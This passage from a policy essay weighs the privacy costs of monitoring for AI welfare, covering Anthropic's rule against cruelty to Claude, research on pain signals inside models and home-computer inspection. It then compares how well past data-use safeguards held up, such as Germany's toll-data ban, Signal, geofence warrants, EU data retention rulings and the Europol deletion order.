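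Controlling a scarce ingredient, where one exists, is better than watching people. Governments can monitor enriched uranium without putting cameras in every home because the material is hard to make and few people need it. Advanced AI chips are similar for now, since only a few companies can make them and the largest systems need thousands. Tracking those chips could reduce the need to watch people, as long as dangerous AI requires them. If dangerous AI can eventually run on an ordinary laptop, tracking data-centre chips will no longer be enough, and Bostrom's argument for watching individuals will be harder to dismiss.

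## Monitoring for the welfare of AI systems

Unlike the surveillance Bostrom imagined, which was meant to protect people, AI welfare monitoring would protect AI systems in case they can suffer or have other interests that matter for their own sake. Nobody knows whether any current system can or does. Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, notes that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 put the chance that it was conscious at 15% to 20%, and that the company's welfare researcher, Kyle Fish, had estimated 15% in 2025. The model's figure is weak evidence, because the model learned to answer such questions from human writing and Anthropic's training.

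The risk to people's privacy depends on what the monitoring covers. A developer can study a model's states and outputs with prompts written by its staff, which takes almost no personal data. To study how customers treat a model, a company has to examine their conversations. To find out what people do with models on their own hardware, a government would have to inspect their computers.

### Studying the model itself

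In September 2026 three researchers published *The Pain Axis*, an attempt to find a signal for pain inside language models. According to Salvaggio (2026), in *What the ‘AI Torture Chamber’ Debate Got Wrong About the Research*, they wrote sentences such as "The knife slices into my finger", ended each prompt with "I feel:", and recorded the numbers inside the model just before it answered. They did the same with sentences about anger, threats, bad news and painless bodily sensations, then subtracted one set of numbers from the other.

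Suppose a model had only two internal numbers, which averaged 5 and 2 for the painful sentences and 1 and 2 for the others. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives 4 and 0, so the first number tracks pain and the second doesn't. The same subtraction applies to real models, which have thousands of such numbers. A researcher can use the resulting signal as a rough meter while the model processes new text, or strengthen it to push the model towards language about pain. With the signal strengthened, the models wrote about worthlessness and moral failure, even when the prompt was about putting something in a drawer.

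The paper does not claim that the models consciously felt anything. Salvaggio compares it to a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic amplified a signal for the Golden Gate Bridge inside Claude, and Claude began to answer as if it were the bridge.

Because the researchers made up the sentences, a leak of the whole dataset would expose nobody. Much of Anthropic's work before releasing a model carries similarly little risk of exposing people. For example, its staff interviewed Claude Opus 4.6 and examined the model's internal signals when it kept switching between two answers. The signals resembled those for panic and frustration.

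Salvaggio reports that the signal from a model's pain meter responds to insults but falls when the model reads about a broken arm. If a company ran the meter on live conversations, the log of scores would therefore also show which customers had insulted the model, and when. This is a projection, since no company is known to score its customers' conversations this way.

A company that only wants to know how often users are cruel to its AI could keep totals and discard the names. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes a study of how people use Claude for politics, based on 250,000 conversations from a single week. Requests about whom or what to vote for appeared in about 0.01% of American conversations, and violations of the election rules in about 0.002%. A similar study could estimate how often people torment Claude. The study also shows how easily a company can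 use conversations it already holds to answer a new question.

### Anthropic's rule on cruelty

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) set the ban to take effect on 12 November. The company intends it for extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose", according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*.

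The A.V. Club's *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends*, which mocks the idea, quotes the policy's exemptions. They cover common frustration and pushback, dark themes in creative work, and testing or research. The rules allow a user to swear at Claude for breaking a program, or a novelist to ask it for a torture scene.

Anthropic's main way of enforcing its ban on sustained, needless abuse of AI models predates the ban. In August 2025, it gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end a conversation, as part of what it called exploratory work on model welfare. The models were to use it as a last resort, after refusing and trying to change the subject, and not if the user seemed at risk of harming themselves or anyone else. The penalty is mild because, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* points out, the user can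 start a new chat.

The rule against cruelty is part of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which allows the company to warn, restrict, suspend or cut off anyone it suspects of violating any part of the policy. Anthropic can therefore ban people for cruelty, but it is less clear whether it would. Sood's *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (2026) notes that the rule's wording doesn't mention bans, and Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026) reports that Anthropic has not confirmed whether it might ban repeat offenders. If it did, its published total of banned accounts would not show how many were banned for cruelty.

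The rule also covers developers, businesses and people who use other companies' products built on Claude, but Claude can end conversations only on Claude.ai and in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If someone torments a shop's customer service bot that runs on Claude, Anthropic would have to rely on its own monitoring or on the shop to enforce the rule.

### Whether anyone has to read the conversation

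If a user spends two hours typing threats at Claude for fun, Claude can ask the user to stop, try another subject and finally end the conversation, after which the app accepts no more messages in it. This can work without an employee seeing the exchange or the company keeping a copy, as can the crisis-line messages that Canada's Bill C-34 would require.

Anthropic has not promised that nobody will read a user's conversation. Its policy assigns "detection and monitoring" for every rule to a Safeguards Team but doesn't explain when a person looks at a conversation. The retention rules for its most capable models also don't make clear whether the "potential harm" that can trigger human review includes harm to a model. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic may use consumer conversations to improve future models if the user agrees or after a safety review. If a flag for cruelty counts as a safety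 flag, an angry user's conversation could end up as training data.

There would also be a legitimate reason to let people read some of these conversations. The ban depends on whether cruelty has a purpose, and Claude has to judge that from the text alone. For example, a woman preparing to confront a violent former partner might type his insults at Claude to practise her replies. If she doesn't explain why, Claude might mistake the conversation for needless abuse and end it when she needs it.

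Someone has to compare Claude's decisions with the conversations to find out how often it makes this mistake. As of October, according to Goa, Anthropic had not even published how often Claude ends a conversation. Anthropic could publish that count and let users submit an ended conversation for review if they thought Claude was wrong to end it. This would find some of the errors without letting staff browse other conversations.

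A tougher penalty would create a need for more records and more reading of conversations. As long as the only penalty is the end of a chat, a user loses only a few minutes to a mistake. If Anthropic instead banned anyone with five ended conversations, it would have to keep a tally for every account. A wrongly banned user would also want to appeal, which would require someone to read all five conversations.

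### What philosophers have proposed

Most proposals for protecting digital minds (AI systems whose interests would matter morally) put the duties on developers. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argued in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that such minds could have very strong claims on us, because people could copy them in enormous numbers and some might feel far more intense happiness or suffering than humans can. In a later paper, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, they suggested that AI companies make someone responsible for their systems' interests and save copies of the systems so that people who understand more could later make up for any mistreatment.

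Anthropic has promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Saving a model requires no information about its users.

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, recommends that companies acknowledge the issue of AI welfare, assess their systems for evidence of consciousness and agency, and prepare policies for treating them with appropriate concern. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) for precautions proportionate to the risk, chosen with the help of citizens' panels. In 2021, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. A government could enforce such a ban by inspecting laboratories.

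So far this monitoring has involved little personal data, because the developer controls the system and can change it directly. That would change if the law protected digital minds from everyone who ran one. Such a law would achieve little if nobody could detect violations, and many could happen in private.

### Looking for suffering on private computers

In late September 2026 someone published an "AI torture chamber" on the code-sharing site GitHub. It used the pain signal to steer small models towards expressions of distress. The models ran locally, outside any AI company's control. In *Someone ‘Torturing’ LLMs in a Robot Prison Has Triggered the Dumbest Debate*, Koebler (2026) quotes an appeal to mass-report the project to GitHub, and Salvaggio mentions reports of death threats against its creator. Cameron Berg, one of the researchers behind the pain paper, called the project "gratuitously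 cruel".

Critics found the project because its creator had published it. GitHub could have removed the page without inspecting anyone's computer, but this would not have affected copies people had already downloaded.

A government that wanted to find people doing the same thing in secret would have to monitor nearly every recent computer, because small models run on ordinary laptops and a chip's location doesn't show how its owner treats a model. Each computer would need inspection software that could examine other programs and resist an owner who tried to switch it off or feed it false data. Software with that much access could also examine the owner's tax returns, photographs and messages.

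An inspector would have to examine the model's internal calculations as well as the prompts. In the pain experiments, a prompt could be harmless because the distressed language came from numbers that the researchers added inside the model. Even with access to those calculations, an inspector may find that a sadist and a researcher run almost identical code. Anthropic exempts research, and an inspector who wanted to do the same would have to find out why the owner was running the program, perhaps from the owner's notes or emails.

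Most of the flags would also be false, as in other scans for something rare. Suppose 10 million people ran models at home and 1,000 of them mistreated the models. If a detector caught 90% of those 1,000 and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, fewer than 1 in 100 of the people it flagged would have mistreated a model. These figures are invented, and they assume that inspectors know what mistreatment is, though there is no accepted test of whether a model can suffer. Some of the people wrongly flagged would have chosen a local model because they wanted to discuss an illness or their marriage without sending the conversation to a company.

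Animal welfare law suggests a less drastic approach. Since 2018, slaughterhouses in England have had to film every area with live animals, keep the recordings for 90 days and show them to official inspectors. The cameras are meant to protect the animals, but they also record workers throughout their shifts, and the workers are the ones who can be punished. There is no well-documented case of the police or immigration authorities using these recordings for another purpose, so the cameras are an example of welfare monitoring that records people, but not of function creep.

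The law restricts inspections of homes much more tightly. Under the Animal Welfare Act 2006, inspectors looking for a suffering animal normally need a warrant to enter a private dwelling. A similar rule for AI would allow routine inspections of data centres that run millions of copies of a model, but require evidence against a particular person before anyone searched a laptop. Such a rule would miss most secret cruelty, as the law on animals presumably does.

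Developers could also reduce the problem by not releasing a model's weights. The essay *Model welfare and open source* asks whether welfare should count in that decision, because released copies spread beyond anyone's control. It illustrates this with a story about a man whose scanned brain is copied so widely that he can no longer have the copies deleted. Withholding weights involves no inspection, but people who would have run the model at home would have to use a company's servers, where the company can monitor their conversations.

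### Suleyman's objection

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, thinks work on AI welfare is a mistake. Jackson (2025), in *Microsoft AI CEO Warns That Treating Models as Conscious Is 'Dangerous'*, reports his argument that it would feed delusions and dependence in vulnerable people. In an August 2025 essay, excerpted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Suleyman predicted that people would believe in the illusion of conscious AI so strongly that they would demand rights and even citizenship for it. He wants companies to build AI that "maximizes utility while minimizing markers of consciousness".

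The neuroscientist Anil Seth agreed with Suleyman that companies should avoid AI that seems conscious, but he disputed that its arrival is inevitable, calling it "a design choice" (Fortune, 2025). Koebler maintains that language models are not conscious and that the technology behind them offers no plausible path to consciousness.

Advocates of precaution reply that nobody knows enough to be so sure, and that ignoring a being that suffers could be a terrible mistake. Even specialists are reluctant to estimate the odds. When the interviewer in *Are AIs People?* (Long and Finlinson) asked two AI welfare researchers for a number, each wanted the other to answer first. Long and Sebo have argued elsewhere that a system deserves some moral consideration if it has even a one in a thousand chance of being conscious.

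This reply is convincing for measures that burden people very little. If there is a 1% chance that Claude can suffer, letting it end a few abusive conversations is probably worthwhile, since this barely inconveniences users. But searching 10 million home computers would violate the privacy of 10 million households whether or not any model can suffer. Justifying the searches would require much better evidence of suffering and some reason to think the searches would prevent it. Precaution alone can't settle how much surveillance is acceptable, because people's privacy is also at risk.

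Suleyman's proposal would also benefit privacy, because a company whose chatbot never seems hurt has less reason to watch how customers treat it. But if the system could suffer, training it not to complain would remove one of the few outward signs of suffering. Researchers would have to rely on internal signals, and the argument over the pain paper suggests they would agree little on what those signals meant.

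### Whether anyone has used welfare monitoring for something else

As of early December 2026, no one was known to have used AI welfare monitoring for another purpose, but there had been so little of it that this isn't very reassuring. The ban on cruelty was barely three weeks old, and outsiders can't see what happens to the record of an ended conversation.

The clearest expansion so far has been from safety to welfare. Anthropic's monitoring was meant to stop people from using Claude to harm others, and the company can now also use it to enforce a rule about how they treat Claude. Anthropic announced the rule openly, so this fits Koops's definition of function creep poorly, and the company has not said that it has built a detector for cruelty. But the rule gives it a reason to add one, and as with other scanning software, adding a category would not require collecting any new data about users.

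Other uses are hypothetical. An employer that stores its staff's prompts could search them for abuse of Claude and discipline people for losing their temper. Police might ask for conversations that Claude ended with a suspect as evidence of a violent character. A loose precedent is that in 2016 the FBI began collecting figures on animal cruelty as a separate crime, partly because many police officers regard it as a warning sign of violence against people. No one knows whether cruelty to a chatbot also predicts violence, and people who shout at software may be harmless or even calmer afterwards. Anthropic could prevent most such uses by letting Claude end conversations without recording this against the user's account.

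## Safeguards that held under pressure

No one is known to have tried to get past the limits on AI welfare monitoring, so their strength is unknown. A safeguard has held under pressure only if someone with power tried to get past it and the safeguard itself stopped them. The Singapore police's fruitless request for a murder suspect's TraceTogether data doesn't count, because it failed for another reason.

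### German motorway tolls: a law that rules out seizure

Germany charges lorries by the kilometre on its motorways. A device in the cab works out the route by satellite, and cameras above the road photograph vehicles to catch drivers who haven't paid. The operator, Toll Collect, therefore holds number plates, places and times that detectives could use to reconstruct a lorry's movements.

The first version of Germany's lorry toll law allowed the data to be used only for collecting the toll and checking payment. That limit failed its first test in August 2003, more than a year before the toll started, when a local court in Gummersbach ordered the seizure of toll data after the theft of a container lorry fitted with a Toll Collect device. The German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages) explains in *Zulässigkeit der Verwendung von Daten aus dem Maut-System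 zur Strafverfolgung* (2005) that the court read the limit narrowly, in light of the rules on police access to phone records. Similarly, prosecutors in Rhineland-Palatinate later found room for exceptions in the ban on using contact tracing data.

The federal data protection commissioner suggested clarifying the law, and in 2004 parliament added a sentence that forbids any "transfer, use or seizure" of toll data under other laws. As a result, courts can no longer use the code of criminal procedure to order the seizure of toll data.

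In 2005 a lorry driver killed someone with his vehicle, and the law barred prosecutors from using toll data to investigate. The interior minister said his ministry was working on a bill to lift the ban. The civil liberties group Humanistische Union, in *Bundesregierung will den gläsernen Autofahrer*, objected that parliament had approved the toll system only on condition that the ban applied. The research service thought the ban would be constitutionally doubtful only if toll data were the sole means of solving a murder or similar crime, and saw no sign of that in this case. It also suggested that parliament consider the exceptions found in general data protection law, but parliament left the ban in place.

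The police have sometimes solved crimes without the toll data. Between 2008 and 2013, a lorry driver fired hundreds of shots at other vehicles on German motorways. Investigators caught him by setting up their own number-plate readers and comparing the results with phone records. Later in 2013, the interior ministry again proposed giving police access to the toll data, but the proposal failed.

A 2016 murder near Freiburg is a harder case for defenders of the ban. Austrian police can use their country's toll records, which helped investigators identify the killer, a lorry driver who had earlier murdered a student in Austria. Politicians in Freiburg's state then asked for similar access to German toll records. German legislators have kept the ban without exceptions, knowing that it will occasionally protect a murderer.

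The ban still applied in 2026. The latest amendment, *Viertes Gesetz zur Änderung mautrechtlicher Vorschriften* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), lets inspectors collect more information from the devices in lorries but doesn't open any of it to the police. The committee report on the bill, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Verkehrsausschusses* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2025), records arguments about electric lorries and road funding, but no party raising police access. Toll Collect's privacy notice, *Data protection*, lists the transport authority, Austria's toll operator, payment companies and contractors as recipients of data. It gives a maximum of 120 days for keeping the toll data the company uses for traffic statistics.

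The ban on police access has survived for 22 years, though the system has grown and other limits have loosened. Until 2023, anyone using the data for a purpose other than the toll had to anonymise it first. Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Dritten Gesetzes zur Änderung mautrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2023), a government bill, proposed also allowing pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and number plates, for purposes such as finding out how full lorry parks are. In July 2024, the toll's weight threshold fell from 7.5 to 3.5 tonnes, so the system now tracks many more drivers.

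### Signal and Google: nothing to hand over

The toll ban works only as long as parliament keeps it. The messaging service Signal instead protects its users by keeping almost no data. In 2016 a federal grand jury in Virginia demanded information about two phone numbers, including names, addresses and contacts. One number had no Signal account. For the other, Signal supplied the dates the user had created the account and last connected. A grand jury in California also received account creation and last connection dates in 2021.

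Signal complied with both subpoenas. Its users' phones encrypt their messages, contact lists and profile names before they reach the company's servers, which deliver messages without recording who wrote to whom. When a new user wants to know which friends have Signal, the phone sends their numbers to a secure enclave, which looks for matches and doesn't keep the list.

Signal's design has held against prosecutors' subpoenas, though investigators who seize an unlocked phone can still read the messages on it. A law requiring Signal to collect more would be a tougher test, and Signal has not yet faced a legislature determined to change its design. In 2023 Signal threatened to leave Britain if a new online safety law forced it to weaken its encryption. Parliament passed the law with a power to require scanning, but ministers said the regulator would not use that power until suitable technology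 existed.

Google gave up a large store of location data, which its Location History service had collected from users' phones and kept on Google's servers. American police had begun asking for data on every phone near a crime scene, using what became known as a geofence warrant. Google received 982 of these warrants in 2018 and 11,554 in 2020. To answer each one, it had to search the records of everyone who used the service, because it could not know in advance whose phones had been in the area.

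In December 2023 Google announced that it would move users' location history onto their own phones. Users could still keep a backup on Google's servers, encrypted so that Google couldn't read it. I Am Not the Product, a privacy website, reports that Google stopped responding to geofence warrants entirely in 2025. A judge can still approve a search of a particular suspect's phone, but Google no longer has a central collection that it can search for everyone in an area.

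Google made this change voluntarily and could reverse it. Police may still be able to get location data from other companies, since the same website lists Microsoft, Yahoo, Uber and Snap as storing it on their servers. A court ruling can protect people from searches of all these companies' records, whereas Google's redesign covers only its own.

### Europe's data retention rulings

In 2006 the European Union required phone and internet companies to keep metadata on all their customers for six months to two years. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the directive in April 2014, largely because it covered everyone, including people with no connection to any crime. The next day the phone company Tele2 told Sweden's telecoms regulator that it would stop keeping the data. The police complained, and the regulator ordered Tele2 to start again under Swedish law.

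Tele2's challenge reached the Court of Justice, which ruled in December 2016 that national laws also could not require general retention, even to fight serious crime. Governments with objective reasons could still order companies to keep data on particular groups or places.

Several governments considered this unworkable because the police rarely know beforehand whose records they will need. In October 2020, in cases from France and Belgium, the court allowed two large exceptions. A government facing a genuine and serious threat to national security could order companies to keep everyone's metadata for a limited period. Governments could also require companies to keep all customers' IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, to help fight serious crime.

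France has used the security exception to require retention with little or no break. Its highest administrative court decided in 2021 that the country faced a continuing threat. Each retention order since then has been temporary, as the Court of Justice required, but the government has repeatedly renewed it for another year.

In 2022 the court refused to go further, ruling that Ireland could not require general retention of phone records to fight even serious crime. The case concerned Graham Dwyer, whose murder conviction in Ireland rested partly on such records. The Irish courts still upheld his conviction. In April 2024 the court relaxed the rule on IP addresses, allowing a French agency to use them to identify people who illegally shared films and music. Internet providers had to keep the addresses strictly separate from other data, so that nobody could use them to build a picture of a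 person's life. In less than four years, the accepted purpose had widened from serious crime to file sharing, much as BT's child abuse filter had expanded to cover film piracy.

Germany has tried three times to write a data retention law. Its constitutional court struck down the first in 2010. The second, passed in 2015, had hardly operated when German courts, and then the Court of Justice, found it incompatible with EU law. The third, Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026), is a narrower government bill from April that centres on keeping IP addresses for three months. It cites child abuse images, online drug markets and fake shops as crimes in which the address may be an important trace. This argument is reasonable, because if investigators have only an IP address and the provider has already deleted the record of who was using it, the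 investigation may end.

The court's position on phone records has held since 2014, although governments kept raising the same question. They still can't require companies to keep records of everyone's calls and locations just to fight ordinary crime. But each time the court clarified an exception, governments could retain more data, and France's repeated renewals make the limit on retaining data for national security look weak.

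### Chatrie and searches of an area

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Witness accounts and security footage suggested he had been talking on a phone, but the police had no suspect. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) describes the warrant they then obtained for Google's location data.

1. Google gave the police anonymised data on every phone within 150 metres of the building, from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after it.
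2. Officers shortened the list, and Google supplied two hours of movements for the phones that remained, including places outside the circle.
3. Officers shortened the list again, and Google identified three users. One was Okello Chatrie.

A circle with a radius of 150 metres covers about seven hectares, and this one included part of the neighbouring church. Anyone at the church could have been on the first list without doing anything suspicious. The magistrate approved the procedure at the start, but the officers decided whose movements to keep following and whose names to request.

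The government argued that Chatrie had given up his privacy by letting Google record his location, and that two hours of data revealed too little to matter. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court rejected both arguments by six votes to three. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that the court had protected days or months of location records held by phone companies in an earlier case. The new ruling extended that protection to a few hours of records held by a technology company.

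Location History was also more revealing than the phone company records. It logged a phone's position about 720 times a day rather than 101, was accurate to within about 20 metres, and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that Chatrie had no expectation of privacy in the data.

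The ruling means that police need a valid warrant for this kind of data. The police in Virginia already had a warrant, but the court did not decide whether it was valid. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the majority left lower courts to decide whether the police had sufficient grounds for the search and had described its targets precisely enough. *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail* (Macdonald, 2026) points out that the decision does not ban such searches. In 2024, a different federal appeals court had called geofence warrants unconstitutional because they require a search of everyone's records to find a few people.

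Chatrie may not benefit from his victory. The trial judge found that the warrant plainly violated the Constitution, but admitted the evidence because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. His conviction could stand for the same reason, as Dwyer's did in Ireland. Both men's cases helped establish limits on later searches, although the police had already used their data.

The court's reasoning could eventually matter for chatbots. It compared Location History to emails, documents and calendars, which users regard as their own even though a company stores them. A conversation about a divorce or an illness seems at least as private. But the case concerned location data that police obtained with a warrant, so the court did not decide how the rule applies to chatbots or to data that an agency buys.

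### An order Facebook obeyed and an order Europol escaped

Data protection regulators can investigate on their own initiative, whereas courts usually wait for someone to bring a case. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, the companies assured users that their information would stay separate. In August 2016 WhatsApp changed its terms so that it could share account data with Facebook, partly to improve advertising. The data included phone numbers that people had supplied to send messages, which Facebook would now use to help profile them.

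In September 2016, Hamburg's data protection commissioner ordered Facebook to stop collecting data on Germany's 35 million WhatsApp users and delete what it had already received. Facebook replied that Irish law applied because its European headquarters were in Dublin. It asked a court in Hamburg to suspend the order and lost in April 2017. An appeals court also sided with the commissioner in early 2018. Facebook had meanwhile paused the use of European WhatsApp users' data for advertising.

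The order succeeded partly because of its timing. In May 2018 new EU rules gave Ireland's regulator the lead role in supervising Facebook. When WhatsApp changed its terms again in 2021, Hamburg could issue only a three-month emergency ban, and the board of European regulators declined to extend it across the EU.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, had less success with Europol, the EU's police agency. National police forces had sent Europol enormous datasets from their investigations. Europol's rules allowed it to process data on suspects, victims, witnesses and a few other groups, but the datasets also covered many people with no established link to a crime. The supervisor reprimanded Europol in 2020, saw too little improvement, and in January 2022 ordered it to delete any data it failed to sort within a fixed period. Europol had a year to comply for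 data it already held.

Europol never had to finish complying with the order, because the EU was already revising the agency's founding law and the new version took effect that June. It let national authorities ask Europol to keep using data it had received before the change, including data covered by the order. The supervisor argued that legislators had retroactively legalised what it had found unlawful, and asked an EU court to annul the provisions. The court dismissed the challenge in 2023 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the provisions were lawful.

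Even a company as powerful as Facebook could not change German law, whereas Europol had the support of governments that helped write its rules. A regulator can therefore be effective against a company but much weaker against an agency whose political allies can change the law.

### How the cases compare

| Safeguard | Who pushed | Result | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| US census confidentiality law | War agencies and a new census director | Congress suspended it | 1929 to 1942, and again since 1947 |
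| Contact tracing apps with no central list | Governments that wanted central apps to work better on iPhones | Apple didn't relax its restrictions; police hardly tested the design | Until the apps closed |
| Ring's decision to end police request posts | Ring itself, with a police supplier | Ring brought requests back | January 2024 to September 2025 |
| Court limits on sharing Medicaid data | Immigration and health officials | Judge narrowed the sharing, but officials sent too much | Since August 2025, on a temporary basis |
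| Zero data retention for Anthropic's most capable models | Anthropic, for safety reasons | Replaced by 30-day retention, with customer storage as a later option | Until June 2026 |
| German ban on police use of toll data | A local court, police and interior ministers | Failed in 2003, held after parliament rewrote it | Since 2004 |
| Signal's minimal records | Federal grand juries | Signal had only two dates to give | Since at least 2016 |
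| Google's location history on phones | Police with geofence warrants | Google had no central collection to search | Since 2025 |
| EU rulings on data retention | National governments | Held for phone records, with growing exceptions | Since 2014 |
| Chatrie ruling on location data | US government | Police access counts as a search; limits on area warrants undecided | Since June 2026 |
| Hamburg's WhatsApp order | Facebook | Facebook lost in court and paused the data use | September 2016 to May 2018 |
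| Deletion order against Europol | Europol and EU legislators | New law let Europol keep using the data | January to June 2022 |

How long a safeguard has lasted doesn't measure its strength exactly. A rule that has stopped five serious attempts in ten years has a better record than one that has faced a single attempt in twenty. Signal has faced few known demands that tested its design, while German officials pressed for toll data several times.

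### Five ways safeguards fail

A legislature can amend the rule, and this does the most damage when the change applies to data that people have already given, as it did with the 1940 census and Europol's files. A ban on using existing records for new purposes would help, but if the ban is in an ordinary statute, the legislature can amend that too. Constitutional rights are harder to change. Deleting the data early is more reliable still, because a later law can't recover records that no longer exist.

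Emergencies make people accept exceptions they would otherwise resist, as Congress did with the census after Pearl Harbor. An expiry date limits the damage only if the emergency ends. The census exception lapsed after the war, but France has kept renewing its data retention orders. A renewal rule could require the government to show what the previous year's data achieved and to persuade an independent reviewer that the threat still justifies keeping everyone's records.

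Exceptions can also expand without an emergency. Once the police may use data for murder cases, someone will ask why they can't use it for lesser crimes, as some members of Singapore's parliament did with TraceTogether. Germany's toll law avoids this by allowing no exception for any crime, which means the police can't use toll data even in an occasional case like the Freiburg murder. If a legislature does want an exception, defining it by something an outsider can check is safer. Officials still broke the address requirement in America's tax law, but the requirement made the breach easy for judges to see.

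A good rule has little effect when enforcement is weak. Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photos from websites and built a face recognition service for the police. France's regulator ordered it to stop processing French residents' data and delete the data it held, then fined it €20 million in 2022 when it did not comply. Clearview still did not comply, so the regulator added €5.2 million the next year. The company has no office in the EU and maintains that EU law doesn't apply to it, which makes the fines hard to collect. In 2024 the Dutch regulator fined it another €30.5 million and said it was looking into holding the company's directors personally responsible.

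A new government may not need to change the law to weaken a safeguard. It can abandon a promise made by its predecessor, as happened with American Medicaid data, or remove the people who enforce a rule. In January 2025 the Trump administration removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews American counterterrorism surveillance. The laws the board oversaw stayed the same, but its one remaining member fell short of the quorum needed to open new investigations.
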